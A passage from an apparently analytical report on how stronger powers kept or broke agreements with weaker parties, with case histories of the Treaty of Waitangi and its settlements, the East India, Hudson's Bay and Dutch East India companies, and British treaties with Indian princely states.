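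Other nations have annuities that have never risen. *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation sued the federal government in July 2026 over a payment of $5 a year that dates from 1899. Its chief argues that the people who signed the agreement, Treaty 8, expected the benefits to keep their value. Treaty 8 has no clause providing for increases like the one in the Robinson treaties. A court will have to decide whether a government breaks its promise when it keeps paying the stated sum while inflation erodes the sum's value, or whether the loss is what this report calls lawful decline.

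## Case history of the Treaty of Waitangi and its partial redress

In February 1840 Captain William Hobson, acting for the British Crown, signed a treaty with Māori chiefs at Waitangi, in the north of New Zealand. About 80,000 Māori and 2,000 settlers lived in the country at the time. Within a few decades the settlers outnumbered Māori and had the army's backing, and the Crown, which came to mean New Zealand's own government, had broken its main promises about land. The Crown began to apologise and return some of the property more than a century after Māori lost the power to resist by force.

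### What each side signed

Britain wanted to govern the growing number of its subjects in New Zealand. The New Zealand Company, a private colonising firm, forced the government to act by planning its own settlements, according to *Signing of te Tiriti*, a guide from the Waitangi Tribunal, the commission that now investigates Māori claims. London told Hobson to obtain Māori consent first. Britain had already acknowledged a declaration of independence by northern chiefs, so it could not easily treat the country as unclaimed. Hobson also had only a few officials, in a country where Māori had muskets and outnumbered settlers by forty to one.

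More than 500 chiefs had signed by the end of the year. Only 39 signed a sheet in English, and the Māori text is not an exact translation of the English.

| Subject | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Chiefs cede sovereignty | Chiefs give *kāwanatanga*, or governorship |
| Property | The Queen guarantees undisturbed possession of lands, forests and fisheries for as long as Māori wish to keep them | The Queen guarantees *rangatiratanga*, the chiefs' authority over their lands and treasured things |
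| Land sales | Only the Crown may buy | Chiefs agree to sell to the Queen at agreed prices |
| People | Royal protection and full citizenship | The same rights and duties as the people of England |

Māori knew the word *kāwanatanga* from the New Testament, where it described the office of Pontius Pilate, and from the governor of New South Wales. The British meant more by it but did little to explain this. Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki* reports that the British stressed protection and a personal bond with Queen Victoria, and played down how absolute the transfer of authority was. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal concluded that the northern chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty.

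That dispute makes it hard to judge whether the Crown broke the treaty simply by ruling. Land is a clearer test, because taking it without the owners' consent breaks both versions.

### Buying the South Island

Disease reduced the Māori population while migrants arrived in large numbers. There were 59,000 settlers and 56,000 Māori in 1858, and 701,000 settlers and 42,000 Māori in 1896, according to Te Ara, the official encyclopedia of New Zealand.

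The Crown acquired most of the country before the main wars, nominally by purchase. Pool and Kukutai estimate in their population history, *Taupori Māori*, that 65 per cent of the land had left Māori ownership by 1860. NZHistory's *Maori land loss, 1860-2000* reports that the Crown and the New Zealand Company had bought nearly 99 per cent of the South Island by 1865.

The government was the only lawful buyer of Māori land, so it could pay little and resell to settlers for more. In *Te tango whenua*, a history of how Māori lost their land, Boast thinks Britain probably adopted this rule because it was standard colonial practice, and partly to protect Māori from private speculators. He also doubts that every seller understood what a sale meant, particularly in districts where nobody had sold land before.

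The clearest breaches of this period concern land that sellers were supposed to keep. In 1848 the Crown paid Ngāi Tahu, the South Island's main tribe, £2,000 for about 20 million acres. The deed promised reserves, but officials marked out only 6,359 acres, or roughly ten acres a person. Ngāi Tahu numbered a few thousand at most and could not have fought the Crown over it. According to Te Ara's *Māori land in the North Island, 1860–1939*, European ownership in the North Island, where most Māori lived, had advanced substantially by the early 1860s only in Wairarapa, Hawke's Bay and Auckland. This difference is consistent with land being safest where its owners had the most bargaining power, though the South Island's empty grassland was also easier to sell and better for sheep.

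### War and confiscation

In 1858 several North Island tribes chose a king, partly to stop land sales. War broke out in Taranaki, on the west coast, in 1860, after the governor tried to buy a block of land from a minor chief over the objections of a senior one. On 5 May 1863 the colony's premier, Alfred Domett, proposed confiscating the land of Māori "in a state of rebellion". British troops invaded Waikato, the king's own region, two months later. Confiscation was supposed to punish Māori for fighting in this campaign, the main one of the war. Domett had proposed it before the campaign began, although fighting in Taranaki had already resumed.

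Parliament passed the New Zealand Settlements Act that December. It allowed the governor to take land for settlement and denied compensation to anyone who had fought the Crown, helped those who did, or refused to hand over weapons. According to an official summary from 1891 in the National Library's Papers Past archive, 3,255,787 acres were taken under the Act, and the government had since restored more than a million. Boast cautions that the government often gave land back to people other than the original owners, and that at Tauranga the Crown soon bought much of what it had returned.

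The government also confiscated land from tribes that had fought on its side, which the law's stated purpose of punishing rebels cannot explain. Past service evidently gave these tribes little protection once settlers wanted their land. Some of the colony's leaders objected. Sir William Martin, a former chief justice, warned in 1863 that confiscation in Ireland had left only a "brooding sense of wrong". By 1869 the minister for Māori affairs, Donald McLean, considered the policy an expensive mistake. But British taxpayers paid for many of the soldiers while the colonists expected to get the land, much as American settlers gained from wars that other taxpayers financed.

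The defeated king and his followers withdrew to the hills south of Waikato, still called the King Country, and kept settlers out until the early 1880s. They held most of that land while they could make it dangerous to enter, but it later became one of the main areas of Crown purchase.

### The Native Land Court

The Native Land Court, which Parliament established in full in 1865, offered a cheaper way than war to obtain land. It turned tribal ownership into titles that individuals could sell. The aims, stated openly in the 1891 summary, were to bring "extensive unproductive lands" within the reach of colonisation and to rid Māori of their "communistic habits". Parliament also gave up the Crown's exclusive right to buy Māori land, changing a term of the treaty without negotiating with its Māori signatories.

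At first the court could name no more than ten owners for a block, whatever its size. Those ten may have been meant as trustees for the rest of the tribe, but the law treated them as owners who could sell. In Hawke's Bay, traders gave chiefs credit for building materials, brandy and suits, and the chiefs sold land to cover the debts. An 1873 law required the court to list every owner instead, which let government agents buy shares one at a time. When they had enough, the court divided the block and the agents began buying shares in the rest.

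People who stayed away from the court risked losing their claim to whoever turned up, although in theory nobody had to take land there. Surveys alone could cost 20 to 25 per cent of a block's value. Wī Pere, a chief from the Gisborne area, described families who travelled to distant hearings and ended up owing as much for food as the land was worth.

These sales are difficult to classify. An owner who sold one share at a fair price had suffered only lawful decline. But an owner who lost land because ten relatives held the title had not consented, and one who sold to pay for a compulsory survey had consented only under pressure the government created.

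New Zealand's courts did not help Māori. In 1877 Wi Parata, a chief and former member of Parliament, sued to recover land that his tribe had given to the Anglican Church for a school the church never built. Chief Justice James Prendergast called the treaty "a simple nullity" as a transfer of sovereignty because, he said, Māori had had no political body capable of making one. He also held that courts could not review how the Crown dealt with native title, and that the government had to be "the sole arbiter of its own justice". Britain's Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, disputed this in 1901, but in 1909 New Zealand's Parliament barred Māori from enforcing customary title against the Crown.

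The figures below cover the North Island, which has about 28 million acres. That acreage and the 1895 estimate come from an old newspaper article in Papers Past. The later figures come from another article there, *MAORI LANDS*.

| Date | Māori land in the North Island | Share of the island |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Almost all | Near 100% |
| Early 1860s | Most | More than half |
| 1895 | 9–10 million acres | 32–36% |
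| 1911 | 7.1 million acres | 25% |
| 1920 | 4.8 million acres | 17% |

By 1911 Māori had posed no military threat for decades, and over the next nine years they lost a third of their remaining North Island land. A 1909 law required buyers to get agreement at a public meeting of owners, but the government exempted itself in 1913. By 1920 Māori owned only about 8 per cent of the country's land, according to Tupu.nz's *History of Māori land*, a guide for owners.

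Large-scale buying then ended, although nobody had forced the government to stop. Boast gives much of the credit to Gordon Coates, who became the minister responsible in 1921. Coates had grown up among Māori and worked closely with Apirana Ngata, a Māori member of the opposition. By then, the government had also acquired most of the land farmers wanted, so it gave up less by acting on his sympathy than it would have in 1863.

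### How a party without an army obtained redress

Māori had held four seats in Parliament since 1867. These were too few to stop a majority that wanted land, but they mattered more when the main parties were evenly matched. In 1946 the Labour Party won 42 of the 80 seats, including all four Māori seats. Around that time, Labour governments agreed to compensate Ngāi Tahu and Waikato with fixed annual payments, which inflation later eroded, as it did the four-dollar annuity in Ontario.

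Māori also became harder to ignore. Their numbers recovered, and Pool and Kukutai report that the share living in towns rose from 26 per cent in 1945 to 71 per cent in 1971. In 1975 thousands joined a march from the far north to Wellington against further loss of land. That year a Labour government created the Waitangi Tribunal, but allowed it to investigate only what the Crown did from then on. In 1977 members of the Ngāti Whātua tribe and their supporters began a 506-day occupation of Bastion Point, ancestral land in Auckland that the government planned to sell for housing. The police removed them, but the government later gave the land back. In 1985 another Labour government let the Tribunal hear claims going back to 1840.

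The courts became useful to Māori when Parliament began to write the treaty into its laws. A 1986 Act set up state-owned companies to take over large areas of public land, which would have put that land out of reach of Māori claims. But Parliament included a clause stating that nothing in the Act allowed the Crown to act inconsistently with the principles of the treaty. The New Zealand Māori Council sued, and in 1987 the Court of Appeal ruled unanimously that the Crown could not transfer the land without first protecting the claims. The judges compared the treaty to a partnership whose members must deal with each other reasonably and in good faith.

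This case, usually called the Lands case, gave Māori some bargaining power in seeking redress, because the government could not complete its economic reforms until it had reached an agreement with them. But the government had extended the Tribunal's jurisdiction back to 1840 two years earlier, when no court was forcing it to negotiate. Votes and protest by about a tenth of the population seem too weak to explain that extension alone. A change in what other New Zealanders thought was fair probably mattered too.

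### What the Tribunal can order

The Tribunal decides what the treaty means, including where its two texts differ, and whether the Crown has breached it. In most cases it can only recommend a remedy, which ministers may ignore. Since the agreements that followed the Lands case, it has also been able to make binding orders for the return of land that the Crown transferred to state-owned companies, and of some land under commercial forests. An order takes effect after 90 days unless the parties negotiate an alternative. The Tribunal has seldom used this power, but the possibility of an order strengthens claimants in negotiations.

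In 1993, Parliament barred the Waitangi Tribunal from recommending that the Crown take back private land for claimants. This protected current owners, many of whom had bought in good faith, but it meant that most of the lost land could not be recovered.

### The settlements

Tribes usually negotiate directly with the Crown. In 1994 the government announced a NZ$1 billion limit on total spending for historical claims. Māori at meetings around the country rejected the limit, but the first big settlements fitted within it. Waikato-Tainui, the confederation that lost most in the invasion of Waikato, settled in 1995 for NZ$170 million in land and money and an apology that Queen Elizabeth II signed into law in person. Ngāi Tahu settled in 1998 for the same amount, an apology and the right to buy certain Crown property before anyone else.

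Tribes that settled early risked seeing others get better terms by waiting, so Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu negotiated relativity clauses. Once the total value of all settlements exceeds NZ$1 billion in 1994 money, the clauses entitle Waikato-Tainui to 17 per cent of the total and Ngāi Tahu to about 16 per cent. Each further NZ$100 million of settlements, also in 1994 money, therefore brings them about NZ$17 million and NZ$16 million respectively. The total passed the threshold in 2012, and the Crown began to pay. The clauses show that a weaker party can protect itself against later changes of policy if it gets a precise formula into a contract that courts will enforce.

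By 2018 the Crown had committed about NZ$2.2 billion to settlements. Two of the larger settlements since then, NZ$165 million for Maniapoto and NZ$100 million for Whakatōhea, bring the total to about NZ$2.5 billion, not counting many smaller ones. Te Ao Māori News' *Ngāti Hāua Treaty settlement passes final reading including pardons for their tūpuna* (2026) reports that Ngāti Hāua received NZ$19 million, 64 culturally important sites and pardons for two ancestors after nine years of negotiation.

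Estimates of what Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu each lost start at around NZ$12 billion. Each group's NZ$170 million settlement is about 1.4 per cent of that lowest figure, and most estimates for the settlements as a whole fall between 1 and 2 per cent. These percentages are rough. Much of the land's present value comes from towns and farms that settlers built on it, but counting only its value in the 1860s would leave out the income its owners could have earned from it since.

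When the New Zealand Company founded Nelson, a tenth of the land was supposed to remain with its Māori owners, but the Crown never reserved the full amount. The owners' descendants sued under ordinary trust law rather than the treaty. The High Court held that the land had always belonged to them and that the Crown had been only its trustee, as the National Party's *Te Here-ā-Nuku (Nelson Tenths) Bill passes third reading* (2026) acknowledges. In August 2026 Parliament completed the return of about 3,000 hectares. Here, a claim to specific property, which a court could treat like anyone else's, worked better than a general appeal to the treaty.

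### Treaty law since 2024

In November 2024 the small ACT party, a member of the governing coalition, introduced a bill to define the treaty's principles by statute. According to the McGuinness Institute's *Principles of the Treaty of Waitangi Bill* (2026), the bill would have affirmed Parliament's full power to make laws and everyone's equality before the law. It would also have recognised Māori rights that differed from other people's only where a settlement specified them. Supporters saw this as a guarantee of equal citizenship, while opponents saw one party to an agreement rewriting it without the other. The Spinoff's *Where political parties stand on te Tiriti o Waitangi* calls the protest against the bill the country's largest ever. In April 2025 Parliament rejected the bill by 112 votes to 11, with only ACT's members in favour.

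The coalition made narrower changes instead. A week before that vote, Parliament removed the child welfare agency's duties under the treaty, as RNZ's *Bill unbinding Treaty principles, Oranga Tamariki passes final reading* (2025) reports. In October 2025, Parliament made customary title to the coast harder to prove. It had restricted Māori claims to the coast before. After judges opened the way to such claims in 2003, it declared most of the foreshore and seabed Crown property in 2004, and it didn't replace that law until 2011.

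In February 2026 the government agreed to amend treaty clauses in 19 Acts, the kind of clause that had decided the Lands case. The National Party's *Ensuring Treaty references are consistent* (2026) sets out the changes, which the government announced in May. They would repeal seven references to the treaty's principles, make two more specific, and in ten Acts require officials only to "take into account" the treaty. Ministers said this would make the law clearer. The Tribunal disagreed in July, finding that the Crown had already breached the treaty by deciding without consulting Māori, and that the changes would be "a significant constitutional regression". Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects tribunal call to halt treaty clause review* (2026) reports that the government refused to pause but accepted that it could not pass the bill before the November election. Labour promised to scrap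 it.

The Tribunal's future became an election issue. Tukaki (2026), in *Waitangi Tribunal Review Still Behind Closed Doors as Election Looms*, reported in August that the government had still not published the review of the Tribunal it announced more than a year earlier. ACT and New Zealand First, another coalition party, both campaigned to abolish the Tribunal (Otago Daily Times, *ACT reveals plan to end Waitangi Tribunal* and *New Zealand First announces plan to abolish Waitangi Tribunal*). Parliament created the Tribunal by ordinary law and could abolish it the same way.

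### Is the agreement back in force?

People who call the treaty restored can point out that the Crown has admitted its breaches in Acts of Parliament, returned land, and negotiated new terms with dozens of tribes, which it has kept so far. The 2026 review excludes full and final settlements, so even a government that was weakening other treaty protections left them alone. Settlement money can also grow, as it did for Ngāi Tahu, which has built its NZ$170 million into a business worth well over NZ$1 billion.

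The treaty promised Māori possession of their land for as long as they wished to keep it, but after several generations they have recovered only a small fraction of it. The Crown decided how much it would spend and ruled out returning private land, and tribes that refused its terms could expect only more years of waiting. Money did little to restore the authority that the Māori text had guaranteed to the chiefs. Where courts can enforce the treaty only because of a statute, a majority in Parliament can take that power away.

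The settlements are better described as new, much smaller agreements than as a return to the original treaty. They have not yet faced the test that the treaty failed in the 1860s, because the Crown has given up little that it badly wanted to keep. Thirty years of settlements have cost about NZ$2.5 billion, roughly 2 per cent of what the government now spends in a year.

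## Case histories of colonial trading companies and their local partners

Europe's chartered trading companies offer a better test of the prediction that a stronger party will keep a bargain for as long as it needs what the weaker party supplies. Settlers in New Zealand and the United States wanted land and had little use for the people who owned it, whereas the companies wanted goods that local people grew or trapped and revenue that they paid. The English East India Company in Bengal, the Hudson's Bay Company in what is now Canada and the Dutch East India Company in the Banda Islands needed their partners to very different degrees.

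### The nawabs of Bengal

The nawab of Bengal was nominally a governor for the Mughal emperor but ruled independently. In 1756 the nawab Siraj ud-Daula captured the English Company's settlement at Calcutta. Company troops under Robert Clive retook it, and the Company then joined a plot among the nawab's officers to depose him, choosing one of them, Mir Jafar, as his successor. Aitchison reprints their 1757 treaty in *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds*. The Company promised to make Mir Jafar nawab and to help him against all his enemies. He promised 17.7 million rupees in compensation for the loss of Calcutta, with 10 million going to the Company and the rest to the city's English, Indian and Armenian residents. This was about £2.2 million at the exchange rate printed at the time in The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper.

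After Clive won the battle of Plassey in June 1757, the Company no longer needed Mir Jafar's help against Siraj ud-Daula, but Mir Jafar still needed the Company's soldiers. In 1759 he tried to reduce this dependence by secretly encouraging the Dutch to send seven ships to Bengal as a counterweight, but Clive defeated them.

The next year the Company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Kasim, who gave it the revenue of three districts to pay for an army of 10,500 men. Aitchison, a British official, writes that Mir Jafar had relied on unworthy favourites and "the severest exactions", so that it "became necessary to depose him". But by Aitchison's account, Mir Jafar had made those exactions to pay what he owed, and the Company was his largest creditor under the treaty. The Company had promised its help only if he met his obligations, so it could deny that deposing him broke the agreement.

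Mir Kasim ruled for three years. The Company's employees traded on their own account and insisted on paying no duty. He responded by abolishing duties for all merchants for two years, which removed the employees' advantage, and the quarrel led to war. In 1763 the Company restored Mir Jafar, who agreed to reimpose duties on everyone else and to pay 3 million rupees for the war and lost trade. Company officials also accepted private presents when a new nawab took office, so they could profit from a change of ruler even if the Company did not.

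Mir Jafar died in January 1765. His son agreed to leave the defence of Bengal to the Company and to keep a chief minister whom he could not dismiss without its consent. Later that year the Company took over the revenue and put the nawab on a fixed allowance.

| Year | Nawab | Household, million rupees | Guards and attendants, million rupees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1765 | Najm ud-Daula | 1.78 | 3.61 | 5.39 |
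| 1766 | Saif ud-Daula | 1.78 | 2.41 | 4.19 |
| 1770 | Mubarak ud-Daula | 1.58 | 1.60 | 3.18 |
| 1772 | Mubarak ud-Daula | – | – | 1.60 |

The Company made the cuts of 1766 and 1770 when a nawab had just died and his younger brother needed its support to succeed him. Most of the savings came from the money for guards. This followed from the Company's 1765 argument that its own troops were cheaper and more reliable than any the nawab could raise.

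The treaty of 1770 was to be "inviolably observed for ever", but two years later the Company halved the nawab's allowance without making a new treaty. Its directors in London had decided that 1.6 million rupees was enough for a nawab who was still a child. The allowance stayed the same after he grew up, and Aitchison's edition of 1876 records that the government was still paying that sum.

### The emperor's tribute

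The Company's right to Bengal's revenue came from the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam. He had very little military power, but he could grant a legal title that other rulers recognised. In August 1765, in a group of agreements usually called the Treaty of Allahabad, he granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, for ever. In return he was to receive 2.6 million rupees a year, or about £325,000, which the Company guaranteed. He also received the districts of Kora and Allahabad. The Company could keep whatever revenue remained after it had paid him and covered the nawab's expenses.

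Like a mining company that has already dug its mine, the emperor had little left to withhold if the payments stopped, because he had given a permanent title at the start.

In 1771 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II left Allahabad to recover his capital, Delhi, with the help of the Marathas, a confederacy that was the East India Company's main rival in northern India. He also transferred the districts of Kora and Allahabad to them. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, ended the Company's tribute to the emperor. *British India*, a volume of the Cambridge History of India, reports that in 1773 he sold the two districts to the ruler of neighbouring Oudh for 5 million rupees. The Company argued that the emperor had forfeited his claim by joining its rivals, that they would get the money, and that Bengal could not spare the silver after the famine of 1770.

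The agreement allowed the Company to reduce the tribute only if a foreign enemy invaded the nawab's territory, and then only in proportion to the damage. It set no conditions about where the emperor lived or who his allies were. The Company also kept the *diwani*, although the emperor had granted it on condition that the tribute was paid. When British forces took Delhi from the Marathas in 1803, the emperor came under the Company's protection, so the stated reason for the cut no longer applied. As with the young nawab, the Company kept the cut in place anyway, giving the emperor a smaller allowance instead of reviving the tribute.

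A shortage of money probably explains the timing better. In August 1772 the Company had to ask the British government for a loan of £1 million. Ending the tribute and halving the nawab's allowance saved the Company about £520,000 a year at the 1757 exchange rate.

No outsider had much reason to punish the breach. The ruler of Oudh gained two districts from it. Travers's *A British Empire by Treaty in Eighteenth-Century India* reports that critics in Britain accused the Company of violating the law of nations. But since 1767 the British government had been taking £400,000 a year from the Company, more than the emperor's tribute. In 1773 the House of Commons resolved that everything the Company had acquired by military force or by treaty with foreign princes belonged to the state. Parliament was disputing which British body owned the revenue, not whether to return any of it to the emperor.

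### Trappers and traders around Hudson Bay

The Hudson's Bay Company could not have replaced its Indigenous partners so easily. King Charles II gave it a charter to a vast territory called Rupert's Land in 1670, but for its first century it mostly kept to a few coastal posts and waited for Indigenous people to bring the furs they had trapped. They also supplied the posts with fish and fowl.

The economic historians Carlos and Lewis used the Company's accounts to build an index of the European goods that Indigenous traders received for their furs. At Fort Albany the index stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731. It jumped to 81 in 1732, when the French trader La Vérendrye entered the region. At York Factory, farther north, it had settled at about 70 in 1724 and did not jump until 1738, the year La Vérendrye opened a post nearby. The index kept rising at both posts afterwards.

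Carlos and Lewis attribute the increases to French competition and to higher fur prices in Europe. Their figures suggest that competition decided the timing, since both posts supplied the London market and London prices cannot easily explain why one post raised its payments six years before the other. The traders at Fort Albany got no more than before in 1729, when a beaver pelt sold in London for an average of 9.6 shillings, but about 16 per cent more in 1732, when a pelt sold for only 7.1 shillings. The Company had always needed the traders' furs, but it gave them more of the profit only when they could sell to someone else.

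The higher prices also weakened the trappers' position in the long run by leading them to trap more. Custom let outsiders take beaver for food on another family's land, so a trapper who spared an animal could not be sure of catching it later. York Factory received about 35,000 beaver pelts a year in the 1720s but only 15,500 a year in the 1760s. Carlos and Lewis estimate that beaver numbers fell to about half the level that would have supported the largest sustainable harvest.

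After Britain conquered New France in 1763, merchants in Montreal took over the French trade, and their North West Company became the Hudson's Bay Company's main rival. The two companies merged in 1821, and the merged firm was the only large buyer in the north until traders to the south began to compete with it in the late 1840s. The price index ends in 1770, so it cannot show how much the merger cost the trappers. They could no longer play one buyer against another, but the Company still needed them to trap and had no use for their land without them.

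Canada wanted Rupert's Land for farms and a railway. In 1869 the Hudson's Bay Company agreed to give up the territory for £300,000, while keeping the land around its posts and a claim to one-twentieth of the fertile prairie. The parties negotiated in London without consulting the people who lived there, the First Nations and the Métis, who are of mixed Indigenous and European descent. The Métis of the Red River, led by Louis Riel, kept Canada's new governor out and set up their own government. Their resistance delayed the transfer until 1870 and won them a province, Manitoba, and a promise of 1.4 million acres for their children. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the government had failed to carry out that promise with the diligence that the honour of the Crown required.

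The First Nations got no share of the £300,000 that the Hudson's Bay Company received for its claim to Rupert's Land. At treaty talks in 1874, a chief named Pasqua pointed to a Company trader and said that his people wanted that money. The First Nations had been useful to the Company for two centuries, but that did not protect them once it sold its claim to a buyer who did not need them.

### The nutmeg islands

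The Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, were almost the only place in the world where nutmeg grew, and the Dutch East India Company (VOC) wanted to be the only buyer. *Treaties, Trade and Violence* presents a contract of 1616 in which representatives of the islands agreed to deliver all their nutmeg to the VOC and not to trade with its European rivals or with Asian competitors such as the merchants of Makassar. The VOC had already seized one of the islands, Neira, and built forts there, so the islanders were not bargaining freely.

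The Bandanese continued to sell to others, partly because they relied on Asian merchants for food. The weaker party therefore broke the agreement, or at least the Dutch version of it. According to Histori Bersama, a project on Indonesian and Dutch colonial history, Governor-General Jan Pieterszoon Coen had concluded that the VOC could control the trade only by driving out or killing the inhabitants. The English had traded in the islands and might have helped the islanders, but in 1619 the English and Dutch companies had agreed to stop fighting and share the spice trade.

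In 1621 Coen conquered the main island. The Atlas of Mutual Heritage, a Dutch heritage database, reports that most of the dead had fled to the mountains and died there of hunger and hardship. The Dutch deported about 800 people to Batavia, now Jakarta, and tortured and executed 44 chiefs they suspected of plotting to kill Coen. Others escaped by boat. By one estimate only about 1,000 of the original 15,000 inhabitants survived. The VOC divided the nutmeg gardens among Dutch settlers, and enslaved people did most of the work. Some scholars call the conquest a genocide.

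The Bandanese had bargaining power because they could sell their nutmeg elsewhere. The ability to sell elsewhere also raised fur prices around Hudson Bay, but in Banda it gave the VOC a motive for conquest. Geography accounts for much of the difference. Nutmeg trees grew on a few small islands that a fleet could surround, and the VOC could replace the Bandanese with new workers who learned to tend the trees. Beaver lived across half a continent, and the Hudson's Bay Company had too few men to occupy that territory or trap the beaver themselves.

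Olson's argument that a secure ruler gains by letting producers keep part of their output also fails here. The VOC's profits depended on keeping nutmeg scarce in Europe, so every grower who sold to a rival threatened the price of the whole crop. Letting the islanders keep their land and taxing what they grew would not have solved that problem.

### The Company's shareholders

The English East India Company later became the weaker party in its dealings with Parliament. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which gave ministers some control over the Company's government in India. The Company had protested that the bill would destroy privileges it held "under the most sacred securities that subjects can depend upon in this country". According to *British India*, the Commons passed the bill by 131 votes to 21.

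In 1833 Parliament ended the East India Company's trade and took over its commercial property, though the Company continued to govern India on Parliament's behalf. In exchange, shareholders were to receive a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year on £6 million of stock, paid from Indian revenue. Parliament could buy them out from April 1874 for £200 per £100 of stock, and it set aside £2 million as security. In 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the government of India. The Company then had nothing left to offer or withhold, but the dividend continued. In March 1873 the Commons resolved to redeem it, and Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that members followed the procedure in the 1833 Act, including the written notice. The shareholders were entitled to £12 million, and the Company was dissolved in 1874.

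Parliament took the Company's power but kept its promise to the shareholders. When the terms were set in 1833, the Company still had some bargaining power, since Parliament wanted it to go on running India. This explains why the shareholders got a good price, but not why Parliament still honoured the terms forty years later.

Many East India Company shareholders were voters or had friends in Parliament, and other property owners saw the shareholders' treatment as a precedent. In 1773 the City of London petitioned against the Regulating Act, arguing that its own privileges rested on the same security as the Company's. This fits Olson's account, in which an owner who produces nothing is safe as long as productive owners fear they could be next. No comparable group in Britain thought its own property would be less secure if the Mughal emperor went unpaid.

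Keeping the promise also cost the decision-makers little, because Indian taxpayers, who had no vote in Parliament, paid for it. The emperor's payments would also have come from Indian revenue, but that money would otherwise have gone to the Company and the British government.

The shareholders also had a precise sum, a date and a fund, which made evasion harder. But precise terms cannot be the whole explanation, because the emperor's agreement fixed his monthly payment to the smallest coin, and the nawabs' signed treaties also gave exact figures. In 1870 a British official letter, summarised in the Qatar Digital Library's *Abstract of Letters from India 1870*, concluded that the nawab's family had no claim on the government under the emperor's grant or the treaties. *The Bengal Reversion*, a tract written in the family's defence, replied that the treaties of 1765 had fully recognised the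 nawab as a sovereign. The family had no independent court to settle the question, and the government that owed the money decided it. In 1873, the year Parliament arranged to pay off the shareholders, a special Act put the nawab's debts in the hands of commissioners and declared him incapable of taking on new ones.

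## Case history of British treaties with the Indian princely states

Outside Bengal, the East India Company usually left Indian rulers on their thrones and controlled them through treaties. After 1818 hardly any of these princes could have fought off a British army, yet about 680 of their states still existed in 1910. They ranged in size from a few villages to Hyderabad, which was about as large as Great Britain. More than 500 lasted until Britain left in 1947. Assadi uses these dynasties as evidence that the strong need not dispossess the weak. How well they support this claim depends on what the treaties promised and what the princes could still offer Britain.

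### Paying for the Company's army

In 1798 the Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad, needed protection from the Marathas, who had defeated him three years earlier. The East India Company's governor-general, Lord Wellesley, needed the Nizam's help against Mysore and wanted him to dismiss the French officers who commanded his best troops. Their treaty became the model for what historians call the subsidiary alliance. The Nizam dismissed the French and agreed to employ no Europeans without the Company's consent. He also paid about 2.4 million rupees a year for 6,000 Company soldiers stationed in his territory.

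The allies defeated Mysore in 1799. The next year, according to *The Marquess Wellesley K.G. in India 1798-1805*, the Company enlarged the force to 10,000 men and took over settling the Nizam's disputes with other states. In return, he gave it the land he had just won from Mysore. This freed the Company from worry about late payments, but it also meant the Nizam could not put pressure on the Company by withholding them.

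Panikkar (1929), in *The Evolution of British Policy Towards Indian States, 1774-1858*, stresses that the alliance was permanent, placed the troops inside Hyderabad and cut the Nizam off from other states. Panikkar worked for the princes' representative body, but the treaty's terms support his account. The Nizam had given up his best troops and his freedom to find other allies in return for a promise, the kind of bargain Powell analysed.

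The Nizam fell into arrears on the pay of a second force. The treaty of 1800 obliged him to send troops in wartime, and British officials turned this duty into a permanent army under British officers, which he had to pay in peacetime too. He borrowed from the Company to meet the cost. In 1853 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, made him hand over the administration of Berar, a cotton-growing province, and some smaller districts to cover the soldiers' pay. Hyderabad's government then sided with Britain in the rebellion of 1857. Britain kept Berar, but a later edition of Aitchison's treaties, *A Collection of Treaties Engagements and Sanads Relating to India*, records that it returned two of the districts and cancelled a debt of 5 million rupees.

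### Awadh, 1765 to 1856

The Company could have annexed Awadh, a rich state northwest of Bengal, after defeating its ruler in 1764. Panikkar explains that annexation would have given the Company a long land frontier to defend against the Marathas and the Afghans. Instead, the Company restored the ruler and promised to defend him, with the ruler paying, so that Awadh shielded Bengal.

By 1798 the nawab was paying 7.6 million rupees a year for Company troops. Wellesley then pressed him to disband most of his own army and pay for more of the Company's. When the nawab replied that he could not afford all the Company troops, Wellesley treated this as a reason to take land. In 1801 the nawab ceded more than half his territory. The Company guaranteed him the rest, and he promised to govern it in a way "conducive to the prosperity of his subjects".

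Awadh gradually stopped being useful as a buffer. The Company broke Maratha power in 1818 and annexed the Punjab, on Awadh's far side, in 1849. In 1856 Dalhousie annexed Awadh on the grounds that its king had broken the promise to govern well. The treaty of 1801 did not make annexation the penalty for breaking that promise. A treaty of 1837 would have let British officers run badly governed districts, but any surplus revenue would have gone to the king. The Company's directors in London rejected that treaty, but officials in India told the king only that the Company had dropped part of it. The last king, Wajid Ali Shah, refused to sign away his state and moved to Calcutta, where he eventually accepted a pension of 1.2 million rupees a year.

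The Company deposed Awadh's king for neglecting his subjects. His government did have serious faults, but the protection he received under the alliance had probably made them worse. Thomas Munro, a senior Company administrator, had warned in 1817 that Indians had usually got rid of bad rulers through palace coups or rebellions, and that British troops now prevented both.

The Company's loan agreements with Awadh's royal family outlasted its treaty with them. From 1814, Awadh's rulers lent the Company tens of millions of rupees on the condition that the interest be paid forever as pensions to named relatives and dependants. The pensions survived the annexation, and descendants in Lucknow still collect small sums.

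### States without an heir

Hindu custom allowed a childless man to adopt a son who would inherit from him. Dalhousie accepted that an adopted son could inherit a prince's private property, but he claimed that the state passed to the Company unless the Company had approved the adoption. He used this "doctrine of lapse" to annex Satara after its raja died in 1848, and Jhansi and Nagpur after their rulers died in 1853. The Company had set up the Satara state after defeating the Marathas and promised it to the raja's "heirs and successors". In Nagpur, officials also auctioned the royal family's jewels, furniture and animals, and put the proceeds in a fund for the family's support.

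Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, counts modern Indian districts by how the British acquired the land in them.

| Period | Districts acquired | For want of an heir | For misrule | Ceded or granted | By conquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1757–1805 | 163 | 0 | 1 | 56 | 106 |
| 1806–1847 | 71 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 68 |
| 1848–1856 (Dalhousie) | 34 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
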